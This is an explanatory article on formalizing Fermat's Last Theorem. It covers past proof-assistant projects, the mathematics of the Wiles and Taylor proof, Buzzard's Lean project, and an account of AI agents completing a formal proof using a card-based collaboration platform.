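*On the ingredients for Fermat* (Buzzard, 2024) describes how strangers can work together this way. A volunteer picks a blue item from the blueprint, translates its proof into Lean and submits the code. If it compiles, the organizer can accept the proof without worrying that the volunteer is a crank or has misunderstood the mathematics. This works because somebody has already fixed the statement. An expert still has to read new definitions, and someone has to write the blueprint, which Buzzard expected to take him a lot of time.

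### Proving the lemmas

Avigad decided to formalize the prime number theorem in March 2003, and Isabelle accepted the finished proof on 6 September 2004. Four people worked on it, all part-time, and they spent some of that time learning Isabelle and the number theory. The code came to about 30,000 lines, including libraries and a few parts that the proof did not use. Towards the end, Avigad could formalize about a page of Shapiro's textbook in an eight-hour day.

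The last five pages of Shapiro's proof became about 4,000 lines. Much of this was arithmetic that a reader does in their head. At one point Avigad needed

(1 + ε/(3(C + 3))) · n < Kx,

knowing that n ≤ (K/2)x, C > 0 and 0 < ε < 1. The bracket is less than 2, so for positive n the left side is less than 2n, which is at most Kx. Isabelle could prove linear inequalities automatically, but this one contains products and a quotient. Avigad had to apply the rules for multiplying and dividing inequalities by name, and for each rule he had to prove that certain quantities were positive.

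Harrison had similar trouble with facts that are obvious from a drawing. Newman's proof integrates along a closed path that goes around a point once, and Harrison had to prove that the number of turns, called the winding number, is 1. He divided the path into two parts and showed that each contributes a number strictly between 0 and 1, so the total is strictly between 0 and 2. The total must also be a whole number because the path is closed, so it is 1.

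Harrison measured the extra length with the *de Bruijn factor*, which is the size of the formal text divided by the size of the original, with both files compressed. Wiedijk, who devised this version of the measure, found values around 4 in many cases. Harrison's factor was 8.2 for the proof's central analytic lemma and 81.3 for the basic properties of the Riemann zeta function. The second number is misleading because Newman just calls the main property well known. When Harrison compared his code with a book that proves it, the factor was only 3.1. A written proof that is short because the author left things out can therefore be a poor choice for formalization.

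Some lemmas need a program to prove them. The proof of the Four Color Theorem supposes that there is a smallest map that needs more than four colours. It shows that such a map must contain at least one of 633 *configurations*, which are particular arrangements of neighbouring regions. It also shows that each configuration is *reducible*, meaning it cannot occur in such a map, because a four-colouring of a smaller map would lead to a four-colouring of the whole. Checking this for one of the largest configurations involves about 20 million cases, and 137 of the 633 are of that size.

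Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used ordinary computer programs for their proof in 1976, and so had the team that simplified it in the 1990s. A sceptic could rerun the programs, but this would not reveal a programming error. Gonthier wrote his checking program in Rocq's own language and proved that its positive answers are always right:

```
Lemma check_reducible_valid :
  forall cf : config,
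  check_reducible cf = true -> cfreducible cf.
```

The lemma states that for every configuration `cf`, if the program returns `true`, then `cf` is reducible. To prove a particular configuration reducible, Gonthier applied this lemma and let Rocq run the program. Rocq's logic treats an expression and its computed value as the same thing, so the trivial proof that 4 = 4 also proves 2 + 2 = 4. The proof for a configuration therefore fits in a few lines and does not list the 20 million cases, but the kernel has to repeat the computation whenever it checks the proof.

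The reducibility part took only a few months of part-time work, far less than the theory of hypermaps. Gonthier had begun with it in 2000, as a speed test for Rocq, and set a larger goal each time he succeeded. He finished formalizing the whole theorem in 2005. He formalized the reduction from maps in the plane to hypermaps last. He had intended to leave it informal, but changed his mind while drafting the paper.

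Han and van Doorn also wrote programs, in their case to shorten routine steps. In a Boolean algebra, the truth value of "a and b and c" is at most that of a. This is still obvious when a is one of seven terms inside nested brackets, but without help a user has to rearrange the brackets by hand to prove it. Han and van Doorn's tactics unpack such an expression into a list of assumptions, where Lean can find a. Their proofs then looked much like ordinary logical arguments, even though the truth values were elements of an algebra.

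### Cleaning up

A proof assistant accepts an ugly proof if it is correct, so people who only want the theorem can skip tidying the proof. Avigad's team published before tidying theirs, and wrote that their proofs were "not particularly nice" because they had tried to reach the theorem as fast as possible.

Gonthier had to reorganize his code before he could combine his files, which had accumulated over several years and relied on slightly different collections of facts about integers, lists and paths. This took several months of part-time work. He later deleted the colouring program that the project had started with, because a better representation of the configurations had made it unnecessary. The proof is still available, and the project page of *The Four Color Theorem* has instructions for installing it as a library.

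In Lean, cleaning up usually means moving the useful parts into Mathlib. Best and colleagues thought that about 6,000 of the roughly 10,000 lines in the regular-primes project belonged there, and about 3,000 had already been moved through more than 200 separate submissions. Moving code into Mathlib is worthwhile because the library changes constantly, and updates often break projects outside it. The final theorem will probably stay outside, since it is too specialized to be of much use to others.

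Their project also improved Mathlib's existing code. At one stage Lean became so slow that the team could hardly continue. With other Mathlib contributors, they traced the problem to the definition of the ring of integers of a number field, a generalization of the ordinary whole numbers. The way the definition was written made Lean repeatedly search for a kind of multiplication that makes no mathematical sense. After a small change to the definition, Lean checked nearly all of Mathlib's files on the subject much faster. The original definition was mathematically correct, so reading it would probably not have revealed the problem.

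### From 77 theorems to 99

Han and van Doorn write that Wiedijk had maintained the list since 2005. Of the 23 theorems still missing in March 2007, only six were left by 2019, including the continuum hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem (FLT). The other four were formalized within the next five years. In *A formalization of Deligne's theorem*, a talk on 23 May 2024, Karatarakis (2024), a researcher at Wiedijk's university, gave the count as 99, with only FLT missing.

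The exact order in which the last few entries were formalized is hard to reconstruct, because *Formalizing 100 Theorems* sorts each theorem's formalizations by proof assistant, not by date. The insolvability of higher degree equations (entry 16) was probably among the last four, since its Rocq proof dates from 2021.

### Why Fermat's Last Theorem remained

In 2005 the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed verifying Wiles's proof of FLT by computer as a research problem. Only a year earlier, Avigad's team had avoided complex analysis because Isabelle had so little of it. Wiles's proof needs complex analysis and much more. Karatarakis's list of its ingredients includes elliptic curves, modular forms, automorphic representations, Galois representations, Hecke algebras, deformation rings and class field theory. By 2024 people had begun to formalize several of these, but no proof assistant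 had a library that covered them all.

For other entries, people had got around gaps in a library by choosing a different proof. This helped only a little with Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard knew of no proof that avoids either Mazur's theorem on elliptic curves, whose proof takes over 100 pages of difficult geometry, or cyclic base change, which depends on hard analysis. He says in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* that a full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to several thousand pages.

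In April 2024 Mathlib covered most of an undergraduate degree in mathematics and some more advanced material. Every week, at a number theory seminar in London, Buzzard heard about theorems that nobody could state in Lean because the definitions were missing. Adding definitions was slow, since each one also needs its basic facts. In Buzzard's experience, people do this work when they need the definition for a project. This was one of his reasons for starting a project on Fermat's Last Theorem, and he expected the definitions to be useful long before the proof was complete.

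### The project at Imperial College

In October 2023, Buzzard received a grant of about £1 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. The grant frees him from teaching and administration between October 2024 and September 2029. He opened the project to volunteers during an online seminar on 30 April 2024.

Buzzard's aim for the five years to 2029 was to reduce FLT to theorems that mathematicians already knew in the 1980s. He did not promise a complete proof by then. According to the introduction to the *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, the project may assume any result published by 31 December 1989, including Mazur's theorem and cyclic base change. Buzzard summed this up as formalizing Wiles's paper "but not the references", although the project follows a newer proof that Richard Taylor designed for it. Buzzard had asked Taylor for the cleanest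 available route with as little analysis as possible, because Mathlib was stronger in algebra and Buzzard himself preferred it.

In Lean, the team can leave the proofs of the older theorems as `sorry` for now. Buzzard had already formalized the statement of Mazur's theorem by the launch, and he invited others to start a separate project to prove it.

The blueprint is 86 pages long, a small fraction of the full proof. According to the introduction of a 2025 version, the notes do not contain "anywhere near a proof of FLT". Most chapters covered smaller projects, each with a definite goal that a graduate student could work towards. The most active projects concerned adeles and quaternion algebras, which the main argument relies on. Thomas Browning was moving results from another project, on Frobenius elements, into Mathlib.

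In May 2026 the project's entry in Lean's package index still listed it as ongoing, with more than three years of funding left. The reduction of FLT to theorems known in the 1980s was unfinished, and work on many of those older theorems had not begun. At the launch Buzzard had said that some very intelligent people expected AI to turn difficult papers from that period into Lean code within five years. He was sceptical, but called it "a complete unknown variable". Anthropic's agents completed their proof of FLT, including the older theorems it needs, a little over two years after the launch.

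## The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was formalized

According to Anthropic, its agents followed the proof of FLT by Wiles and by Taylor and Wiles, as Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor set it out in a 1995 survey of about 150 pages. The proof is by contradiction. A counterexample to FLT would give an elliptic curve, and this curve would have to match a particular kind of modular form (a type of function) that does not exist. McLarty (2024) writes in *Fermat's Last Theorem* that this geometric strategy is still the only one known to work.

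### From a counterexample to an elliptic curve

It is enough to prove FLT for exponent 4 and for odd primes. If n = kp for an odd prime p, then aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ is the same equation as (aᵏ)ᵖ + (bᵏ)ᵖ = (cᵏ)ᵖ, so a counterexample for n gives one for p. If n has no odd prime factor, it is a power of 2 greater than 2, hence a multiple of 4, and the same argument reduces it to exponent 4. Fermat proved the case of exponent 4, and Euler proved the case of exponent 3, with an error that others could fix. Mathlib has both proofs, which leaves the primes from 5 upwards.

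The next step puts the counterexample in a standard form, which Imperial College London's *Towards a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* calls a Frey package. Dividing out common factors ensures that no prime divides two of the numbers, since it would then also divide the third. Exactly one of the numbers is even, and it can be taken to be b. If c is the even one, for example, the equation can be rewritten as aᵖ + (−c)ᵖ = (−b)ᵖ, because p is odd. Changing all the signs if necessary ensures that a leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The numbers may now be negative, but none is 0.

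The *Frey curve* of this counterexample is

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

An elliptic curve consists of the solutions of an equation y² = f(x), where f is a cubic polynomial with three different roots, plus one point "at infinity". Yves Hellegouarch studied this particular curve in his 1972 thesis but made little progress. In 1984 Gerhard Frey suggested that it could not be modular, a term explained below.

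The *discriminant* of such a curve is 16 times the product of the squared differences between the roots. The roots here are 0, aᵖ and −bᵖ. Two of the differences are aᵖ and bᵖ, up to sign, and the third is aᵖ + bᵖ, which equals cᵖ because a, b and c are a counterexample. The discriminant is therefore

16 · (aᵖ)² · (bᵖ)² · (cᵖ)² = 16(abc)²ᵖ.

A change of variables divides the discriminant by 2¹², giving 2⁻⁸(abc)²ᵖ, the smallest discriminant of any integer equation for the curve. This is a whole number because b is even and p is at least 5.

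The curve degenerates at the primes that divide its minimal discriminant. Modulo an odd prime that divides abc, two of the three roots become equal, but never all three, because a and b have no common factor. Number theorists call a curve *semistable* if it degenerates only in this mild way, and the conditions on a and b ensure that the Frey curve is also semistable at 2. Because the Frey curve is semistable, its *conductor*, a number that records where and how badly a curve degenerates, is the product of the distinct primes dividing abc.

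So the conductor is small, while every odd prime factor of abc appears in the minimal discriminant with an exponent that is a multiple of p. Sutherland (2022), in lecture notes for the MIT course *Elliptic Curves*, points out that the ratio of discriminant to conductor grows exponentially with p. A conjecture by Lucien Szpiro would rule this out for large p, but the proof of FLT does not depend on it.

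### The p-torsion and its symmetries

The points of an elliptic curve can be added. The point at infinity serves as zero, and three points on a straight line add up to zero. The points with P + P = 0 are the point at infinity and those with y = 0. The Frey curve has four such points, which are (0, 0), (aᵖ, 0), (−bᵖ, 0) and the point at infinity.

In general, if the coordinates may be complex numbers, there are p² points for which p copies of the point add up to zero. These points are the *p-torsion*. One can choose two of them, P and Q, so that each of the p² points is iP + jQ for some whole numbers i and j from 0 to p − 1.

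The coordinates of these points are algebraic numbers, which are roots of polynomials with rational coefficients. The algebraic numbers have many symmetries that respect addition and multiplication, such as one that exchanges √2 and −√2. Every symmetry fixes the rational numbers. Since the Frey curve has rational coefficients, a symmetry takes its points to points on the curve, and its p-torsion points to p-torsion points. It takes P to some combination iP + jQ and Q to another such combination, and the four coefficients form a 2 × 2 matrix modulo p. The rule that assigns a matrix to each symmetry is the curve's *mod p Galois representation*.

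These matrices are related to the number of points on the curve modulo a prime ℓ, which is the number of solutions of the curve's equation modulo ℓ, plus 1 for the point at infinity. Let t(ℓ) be ℓ + 1 minus this number. If the curve does not degenerate at ℓ and ℓ is not p, a symmetry called a Frobenius element has a matrix whose trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) equals t(ℓ) modulo p. The representation therefore determines the number of points modulo p for each such ℓ.

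Near an odd prime ℓ where the curve degenerates, the p-torsion points come from p-th roots of a certain number, which ℓ divides exactly as many times as it divides the minimal discriminant. For the Frey curve, that number of times is a multiple of p. Since the p-th root of ℓᵖ is ℓ, taking the root does not require a p-th root of ℓ. The mod p representation therefore behaves at ℓ much as if the curve did not degenerate there. Buzzard calls such a representation "hardly ramified". It behaves irregularly only at 2 and p, and even there the irregularity is limited.

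### Why the representation is irreducible

A mod p representation is *reducible* if the p-torsion has a subgroup of order p that every symmetry maps to itself, and *irreducible* otherwise. For example, the curve y² + y = x³ − x², which a change of variables brings into the form above, has a reducible mod 5 representation. The points (0, 0), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (1, −1), together with infinity, form a group of order 5, and every symmetry leaves them in place because their coordinates are rational.

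Barry Mazur's 1977 torsion theorem rules this out for the Frey curve. By the theorem, an elliptic curve with rational coefficients has at most 16 rational points of finite order. Suppose the Frey curve's mod p representation were reducible. Because the curve is semistable, one can show that either the curve or its quotient by the invariant subgroup has a rational point of order p. Both curves also have four rational points with P + P = 0. Combining these with the point of order p gives 4p rational points of finite order, which is at least 20 and so exceeds the theorem's limit.

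Anthropic's agents had to prove the part of Mazur's theorem they needed. The main object is a curve called X₀(p). Each of its points corresponds to an elliptic curve with a chosen subgroup of order p, except for two points called cusps, 0 and ∞, which correspond to degenerate curves. An elliptic curve E with a rational point of order p therefore gives a rational point x on X₀(p). Modulo each prime where E degenerates, x equals one of the cusps.

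Suppose x equals ∞ modulo 3 and equals 0 modulo some other prime ℓ. Differences of points on X₀(p), such as x − ∞, belong to a group called its Jacobian. Mazur found a quotient of this group, the Eisenstein quotient, that has only finitely many rational elements, so x − ∞ has finite order in it. It is also zero modulo 3, and an element of finite order that is zero modulo 3 is zero. Its reduction modulo ℓ, which is the difference between the two cusps, must then be zero too. But that difference has order equal to the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms, which is 4 for p = 17. This contradiction rules out a mixture of the two cusps, and a further argument, which repeatedly takes quotients of E, handles the remaining possibility.

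Textbook accounts often prove irreducibility with a different theorem. Sutherland, for instance, cites Mazur's 1978 result on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. After the irreducibility proof was complete, a human reviewer remarked that it did not take this route, and an agent that reread the statements agreed.

The agents also wrote a more explicit proof for points of order 19. A rational point of order 19 would give a rational solution of a certain equation in two variables, which would give a rational point on the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15. The only rational points on this curve are (5, 9), (5, −10) and the point at infinity, so only a few cases are left to exclude.

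### What it means for a curve to be modular

A *modular form* is a function f of a complex number z with positive imaginary part. The proof uses cusp forms of weight 2, which satisfy

f((αz + β)/(γz + δ)) = (γz + δ)² f(z)

for all integers α, β, γ and δ such that αδ − βγ = 1 and γ is a multiple of a fixed number N, the *level*. Taking α = β = δ = 1 and γ = 0 shows that f(z + 1) = f(z), so f can be written as a series in powers of q = e^(2πiz). "Cusp form" means that f also tends to 0 at the cusps, and in particular that the series has no constant term.

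The forms that matter here are *normalized eigenforms*. Their coefficient of q is 1, and the others obey multiplicative rules, so that the coefficient of q⁶, for example, is the product of those of q² and q³. At level 11 there is exactly one:

q · (1 − q)²(1 − q²)²(1 − q³)² … · (1 − q¹¹)²(1 − q²²)² … = q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − …

For the curve y² + y = x³ − x² from above, all four pairs (x, y) satisfy the equation modulo 2. The curve therefore has five points, including the point at infinity, and t(2) = 2 + 1 − 5 = −2. Modulo 3 there are again four solutions and five points, so t(3) = 3 + 1 − 5 = −1. These are the coefficients of q² and q³, and t(ℓ) equals the coefficient of q^ℓ for every prime ℓ other than 11, the only prime at which the curve degenerates.

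An elliptic curve is *modular* if some normalized eigenform of weight 2 matches its point counts in this way for all but finitely many primes. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor start from equivalent geometric definitions, while the Lean code, as Asher shows, uses a version with coefficients. There is also a weaker notion for the mod p representation, which is modular if some eigenform's coefficients agree with the numbers t(ℓ) modulo p. (The coefficients can be algebraic numbers, in which case "modulo p" needs a more careful definition.)

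### Proving that the Frey curve is modular

Wiles proved that every semistable elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. He needed a prime p for which the mod p representation was already known to be modular, and the only suitable one was 3. Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had shown that an elliptic curve's mod 3 representation is modular if it is irreducible.

The 48 invertible 2 × 2 matrices modulo 3 form a *solvable* group, meaning one that can be built up in stages from commutative groups. (Entry 16 on the list, the insolvability of higher degree equations, also depends on which groups are solvable.) The proof works through these stages using base change, which transfers modular forms from one number field to a larger one. The corresponding groups for 5 and all larger primes are not solvable, so the method does not work for those primes.

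The Langlands–Tunnell theorem only gives agreement modulo 3. Wiles used *modularity lifting* to get from this agreement to the modularity of the curve itself. The symmetries also act on the points of order 9, 27, 81 and so on, and all of these matrices together make up the 3-adic representation. This representation determines the point counts exactly. For ℓ = 101, a general bound puts t(ℓ) between −20 and 20. Knowing t(ℓ) modulo 3 leaves 13 or 14 possible values, but knowing it modulo 81 leaves only one.

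A mod 3 representation usually has many 3-adic *lifts*, meaning 3-adic representations that reduce to it modulo 3. Wiles considered only those that satisfy certain conditions at each prime. The deformation ring R describes these lifts, each of which corresponds to a map from R to the 3-adic integers. A Hecke ring T describes only the lifts that come from modular forms. The theorem known as R = T states that the natural map from R onto T is an isomorphism, so all the lifts Wiles considered come from modular forms. The elliptic curve's 3-adic representation is one of them, so the curve is modular.

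The proof of R = T enlarges both rings by allowing irregular behaviour at some extra primes, now called Taylor–Wiles primes. Each leaves remainder 1 when divided by a high power of 3, which makes the growth of the rings easy to control. Combining the results for increasingly high powers gives a limit whose structure is so simple that the two rings must agree. Wiles's 1993 version had a gap here, in a bound on the size of a certain group. Faltings (1995) writes in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles* that the paper by Taylor and Wiles "does not close this gap but circumvents it".

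The remaining problem is that a semistable curve E can have a reducible mod 3 representation. Wiles (1995), in *Modular Elliptic Curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, solved it by moving to the prime 5. The mod 5 representation of such a curve is always irreducible. If both representations were reducible, E would have an invariant subgroup of order 15 and would give a rational point on X₀(15), an elliptic curve with only eight rational points. Four of these are cusps. The other four correspond to elliptic curves of conductor 50 and their quadratic twists, none of which is semistable, since 50 is divisible by 5².

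Langlands–Tunnell does not apply at 5, so Wiles used a second curve. The elliptic curves with the same mod 5 representation as E correspond to the points of a curve that is essentially a line. This curve has one rational point, given by E itself, and therefore infinitely many. Wiles could choose one that corresponds to a semistable curve E′ with an irreducible mod 3 representation. Langlands–Tunnell and lifting at 3 show that E′ is modular, so its mod 5 representation, which is also that of E, is modular. Lifting at 5 then shows that E is modular.

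The lifting theorem actually requires slightly more than irreducibility. A cohomology group that vanishes for larger primes can be nonzero for matrices modulo 5, which could break one step of the Taylor–Wiles argument. While checking that step, one of Anthropic's agents worked out where the difficulty comes from and why it doesn't invalidate the argument here.

### Down to level 2

If the Frey curve existed, it would be modular, with a form whose level is the product of the primes dividing abc. This is not yet a contradiction, because many forms of large level exist. The contradiction requires Ken Ribet's level-lowering theorem, which applies to modular elliptic curves whose mod p representation is irreducible. The theorem lets one remove from the level every prime that divides the conductor exactly once and whose exponent in the minimal discriminant is a multiple of p. The resulting form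 may be different, but its coefficients still agree with the curve's point counts modulo p.

The minimal discriminant of the Frey curve is 2⁻⁸(abc)²ᵖ. If an odd prime divides abc k times, it divides the discriminant 2pk times. This is a multiple of p, so the prime can be removed from the level. If 2 divides b m times, it divides the discriminant 2pm − 8 times. This is not a multiple of p, because p does not divide 8, so 2 remains in the level. Ribet's theorem therefore gives a normalized eigenform of weight 2 and level 2. The theorem assumes irreducibility, which the proof establishes using Mazur's work.

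The proof that there is no such form uses the expression f(z)dz, which does not change when (αz + β)/(γz + δ) replaces z. By the definition of weight 2, f(z) gains a factor (γz + δ)². The derivative of the new variable is 1/(γz + δ)², so dz gains the inverse factor and the two cancel. f(z)dz is therefore a differential on the surface obtained by gluing together all points z related in this way and adding the cusps. For level N this surface is X₀(N), the same kind of curve as in Mazur's argument. The number of independent cusp forms of weight 2 equals the surface's *genus*, its number of holes.

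The genus of X₀(2) can be found by hand. An elliptic curve has three points of order 2, and so three subgroups of order 2. X₀(2) is therefore a three-sheeted covering of the surface whose points correspond to elliptic curves alone, which is a sphere. A sphere has Euler characteristic 2, so three separate sheets would have 3 · 2 = 6. Where sheets meet, the total is smaller:

- The curve y² = x³ − x has an extra symmetry that takes (x, y) to (−x, iy). It fixes (0, 0) and exchanges (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so two sheets meet. This subtracts 1.
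- The curve y² = x³ − 1 has a symmetry that multiplies x by a complex cube root of 1. It permutes all three points of order 2 in a cycle, so all three sheets meet. This subtracts 2.
- Over the point at infinity of the sphere, two of the three sheets meet, which leaves two cusps. This subtracts 1.

The Euler characteristic of X₀(2) is 6 − 4 = 2. A surface of genus g has Euler characteristic 2 − 2g, so g is 0, and the only cusp form of weight 2 and level 2 is the zero function. Ribet's eigenform cannot be zero, since its coefficient of q is 1. This is the contradiction that proves FLT. (For level 11 the same method, with 12 sheets, gives genus 1 and hence the single form in the example above.)

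### The small exponents

Buzzard writes on his blog, Xena, that Anthropic's argument works only for p ≥ 17, while Anthropic's own document describes the part taken from Mazur as covering p = 11 and p ≥ 17. The argument requires the order of the cusp difference, which is the numerator of (p − 1)/12, to be greater than 1. It fails for 5, 7 and 13, where the fractions are 1/3, 1/2 and 1, but works for 11, where the fraction is 5/6. From 17 onwards the fraction itself is greater than 1, so the argument works for every prime above Buzzard's bound as well as at the bound itself. The discrepancy over 11 does not affect the proof, because another theorem covers that case.

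That theorem is FLT for regular primes, which Best and colleagues had already formalized. It goes back to a failed proof of FLT by Gabriel Lamé in 1847. Let ζ be a complex number other than 1 with ζᵖ = 1. Then

(a + b)(a + ζb)(a + ζ²b) … (a + ζᵖ⁻¹b) = aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ.

If numbers built from ζ had unique prime factorization, and the factors on the left shared no prime factor, each would be a unit (a number that divides 1) times a p-th power. Lamé took unique factorization for granted. Joseph Liouville objected, and Kummer showed that it fails for p = 23.

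Kummer found a way to use the argument anyway. Unique factorization always holds for *ideals*, which are certain sets of these numbers, and each factor on the left corresponds to the p-th power of an ideal. The *class number* h measures how far the ideals are from corresponding to numbers, and it is 1 when unique factorization holds. If the p-th power of an ideal corresponds to a number and p does not divide h, then the ideal itself corresponds to a number, and Lamé's conclusion is correct. A prime p is *regular* if it does not divide h, which is also the definition Best and colleagues use in Lean.

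Class numbers are hard to compute, but Kummer found a simpler test for regularity. An odd prime p is regular exactly when it divides none of the numerators of the Bernoulli numbers B₂, B₄, …, Bₚ₋₃. These are the rational numbers Bₙ in the series x/(eˣ − 1) = B₀ + B₁x + B₂x²/2! + B₃x³/3! + …. The ones needed here have the following numerators.

| Bernoulli number | Prime factors of its numerator |
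|---|---|
| B₂, B₄, B₆, B₈ | none |
| B₁₀ | 5 |
| B₁₂ | 691 |
| B₁₄ | 7 |
| B₁₆ | 3617 |
| B₁₈ | 43867 |
| B₂₀ | 283, 617 |
| B₂₂ | 11, 131, 593 |
| B₂₄ | 103, 2294797 |
| B₂₆ | 13, 657931 |
| B₂₈ | 7, 9349, 362903 |
| B₃₀ | 5, 1721, 1001259881 |
| B₃₂ | 37, 683, 305065927 |

The primes 5, 7, 11 and 13 appear as factors in the table, but only after the point where the test for each prime stops. For p = 13, the test stops at B₁₀, and 13 first appears at B₂₆. The primes from 17 to 31 do not appear in the table. For 37 the test runs up to B₃₄, and the numerator of B₃₂ is, apart from its sign, 7,709,321,041,217 = 37 · 208,360,028,141. So 37 is the first irregular prime. The class number of the 37th cyclotomic field is also 37.

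The regular primes therefore cover every odd exponent below 37, far more than the proof needs. Applying the theorem to 5, 7, 11 and 13 still requires a proof in Lean that they are regular, but their cyclotomic fields have class number 1, so Lamé's assumption of unique factorization holds for them.

Written proofs can cite known results for small exponents. Sutherland notes that FLT has long been known for exponents up to 163. According to Karl Dilcher's 2018 slides on Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians working in Kummer's tradition had proved the theorem for all prime exponents below 4,000,000 by 1993. A formalizer would have to formalize those computations to use them, so it helps to have a version of Mazur's argument that leaves only a few small primes to handle separately.

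### The route chosen at Imperial College

Buzzard's project starts in the same way, and Anthropic's agents took the opening reduction from its blueprint. Wiles's proof and the modern proof that Taylor designed both use Mazur's theorem to show that the Frey curve's representation is irreducible. Wiles then worked with the curve at the primes 3 and 5, while Taylor's proof works directly at p, with the hardly ramified representation.

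The argument begins by using a theorem of Laurent Moret-Bailly to find another elliptic curve, A. The coefficients of A lie in a larger number field F, whose embeddings in the complex numbers are all real. The p-torsion of A matches that of the Frey curve, and its torsion at an auxiliary prime has a simple form that number theorists already know how to handle. A modularity lifting theorem at the auxiliary prime shows that A is modular, so the Frey curve's mod p representation is modular over F. This representation has a p-adic lift that is still hardly ramified, and applying the same lifting theorem again shows that the lift is also modular over F.

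Taylor next places this lift in a family with a representation for every prime. The representation at 3 is ramified only at 2 and 3. Estimates that go back to Jean-Marc Fontaine and Andrew Odlyzko limit the size of the number field that such a representation can produce, and an irreducible representation would need a larger field. This gives the contradiction without Ribet's theorem or the Langlands–Tunnell theorem.

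This route makes the definitions easier to formalize. Its modular forms come from quaternion algebras, which are number systems with a non-commutative multiplication. These forms are functions on a finite set, so defining them requires no complex analysis. But proving that each one gives a Galois representation requires, according to Buzzard, class field theory, the geometry of Shimura varieties, étale cohomology and a hard analytic theorem of Hervé Jacquet and Langlands. The lifting theorem must also hold over number fields like F. Imperial College London's *A Blueprint for Fermat's Last Theorem* credits the refinements behind it to at least half a dozen mathematicians after Wiles.

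In April 2024 nobody had published this version of the proof, so there was no paper to work from. Even its easy opening steps needed material that Mathlib then lacked, including the theory used above to show that the representation is hardly ramified.

The classical route stays mostly with elliptic curves and modular forms over the rational numbers, and every step has a published proof that a formalizer can follow. But it draws on more separate theories. Anthropic says its agents had to build, among other things, modular curves and their Jacobians, Hecke algebras, finite flat group schemes and Néron models (a way to study a curve at the primes where it degenerates). The proof of Ribet's theorem also uses quaternion algebras and a p-adic version of the upper half-plane. The proof of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem uses another kind of base change, besides the cyclic one that both routes need,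 and so requires more hard analysis.

The choice of proof also depends on why it is being formalized. The modern proof supplies the general definitions and theorems that Buzzard wants for Mathlib. Anthropic's agents only had to reach FLT, so they could prove the deep theorems in just the special cases that the argument uses. For that purpose, a complete written proof was probably more useful than a modern one.

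## How AI agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

A small team at Anthropic started the run in the early hours of 7 August 2026. One of its members, Tianyi Peng, also has a research group at Columbia University that builds tools for AI formalization. Peng wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on FLT, and Anthropic writes that the result went further than he expected.

The agents used an internal research model, which Anthropic describes as general-purpose and roughly comparable to its Claude Fable 5.1. Dozens of agents worked in parallel, writing formal statements, checking one another's statements and proving them.

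The only mathematics or Lean that people wrote was the one-line goal. During the run they sometimes encouraged the agents or commented on priorities, as when Peng wrote that "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Agents can't use such remarks in a proof, but the remarks may have helped more than their length suggests, because running a large formalization includes choosing what to do next.

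The agents also started with a lot of earlier human work, including Mathlib, the 1995 survey by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, and the blueprint from Imperial College London. They adapted 106 of the 60,474 files in the finished code from Buzzard's project and the regular-primes project.

### Why the first attempts failed

The eleven days do not include several earlier attempts. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success in those attempts but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab where Peng's group works, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. Code from these attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting generated boilerplate, which comes to roughly 700,000 lines.

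Having each agent fill in a different `sorry`, the obvious way to divide a large Lean proof, works badly with many agents for two reasons, according to *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). First, when one agent changes a file, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. Second, agents that edit the same files interfere with each other's work. A project can make them submit changes to a central queue, as software teams do, but then the queue becomes the bottleneck.

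Prove2Me, the platform that Peng's group built with collaborators, keeps each theorem's statement in a separate file from its proof. The statement and its proof, if it has one yet, form a *card*. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so other agents can rely on it before it is proved. They don't have to recompile anything when the proof arrives.

The platform also records which cards depend on which. An agent that is new or has forgotten earlier work can look up the open statements below FLT and choose one. Every card has a searchable description in plain language, and agents are instructed to search before they post a new statement.

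It is hard to say how much of the success is due to Prove2Me. DAPLab writes that it "made it possible", but the lab built the platform. Anthropic also credits it, and the failed attempts are some evidence that it helped, but a proper comparison would need the same model and effort with and without the platform. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the data in their own case studies cannot separate the new platform's effect from that of newer models, because the two arrived together.

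### One card from start to finish

The platform's paper follows a card from Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture. The corners of an n-dimensional cube are the strings of n zeros and ones, and an edge joins two strings that differ in one place. Huang proved that if you choose more than half of the corners, some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours. For n = 2, the cube is a square, and any three of its corners include one that is joined to the other two. That corner has two chosen neighbours, which is more than √2.

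The card `max_degree_ge_lambda_max` concerns a network of points and a symmetric matrix A with a row and a column for each point. The entries are −1, 0 or 1, and the entry for two points is 0 if no edge joins them. An eigenvalue of A is a number λ for which some nonzero vector x satisfies Ax = λx. The card states that some point's number of neighbours is at least the largest eigenvalue of A.

**Posting.** An agent submits the plain-language description, the list of files to import and the Lean statement, which ends in `sorry`. The platform accepts the statement if it compiles, though it may still be false.

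On the public platform, a person has to confirm a project's main goal, the definitions it uses and a few milestone lemmas. The other cards don't need human review. To help, an agent that has seen only the Lean code translates it back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the source. In the FLT run, other agents usually did the reviewing.

Any agent can now submit a proof as a Lean file with a theorem called `solution`. The theorem must match the card's statement exactly, and the file must contain no `sorry` or new axioms. In this example, the proof takes an eigenvector x for the largest eigenvalue λ and picks the point v where |xᵥ| is greatest. Row v of Ax = λx gives λxᵥ as a sum with at most one nonzero term for each neighbour of v, and no term is larger in absolute value than |xᵥ|. If v has d neighbours, then λ|xᵥ| ≤ d|xᵥ|, so λ ≤ d.

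An agent can also submit a proof of the opposite statement, and the platform then marks the card as disproved.

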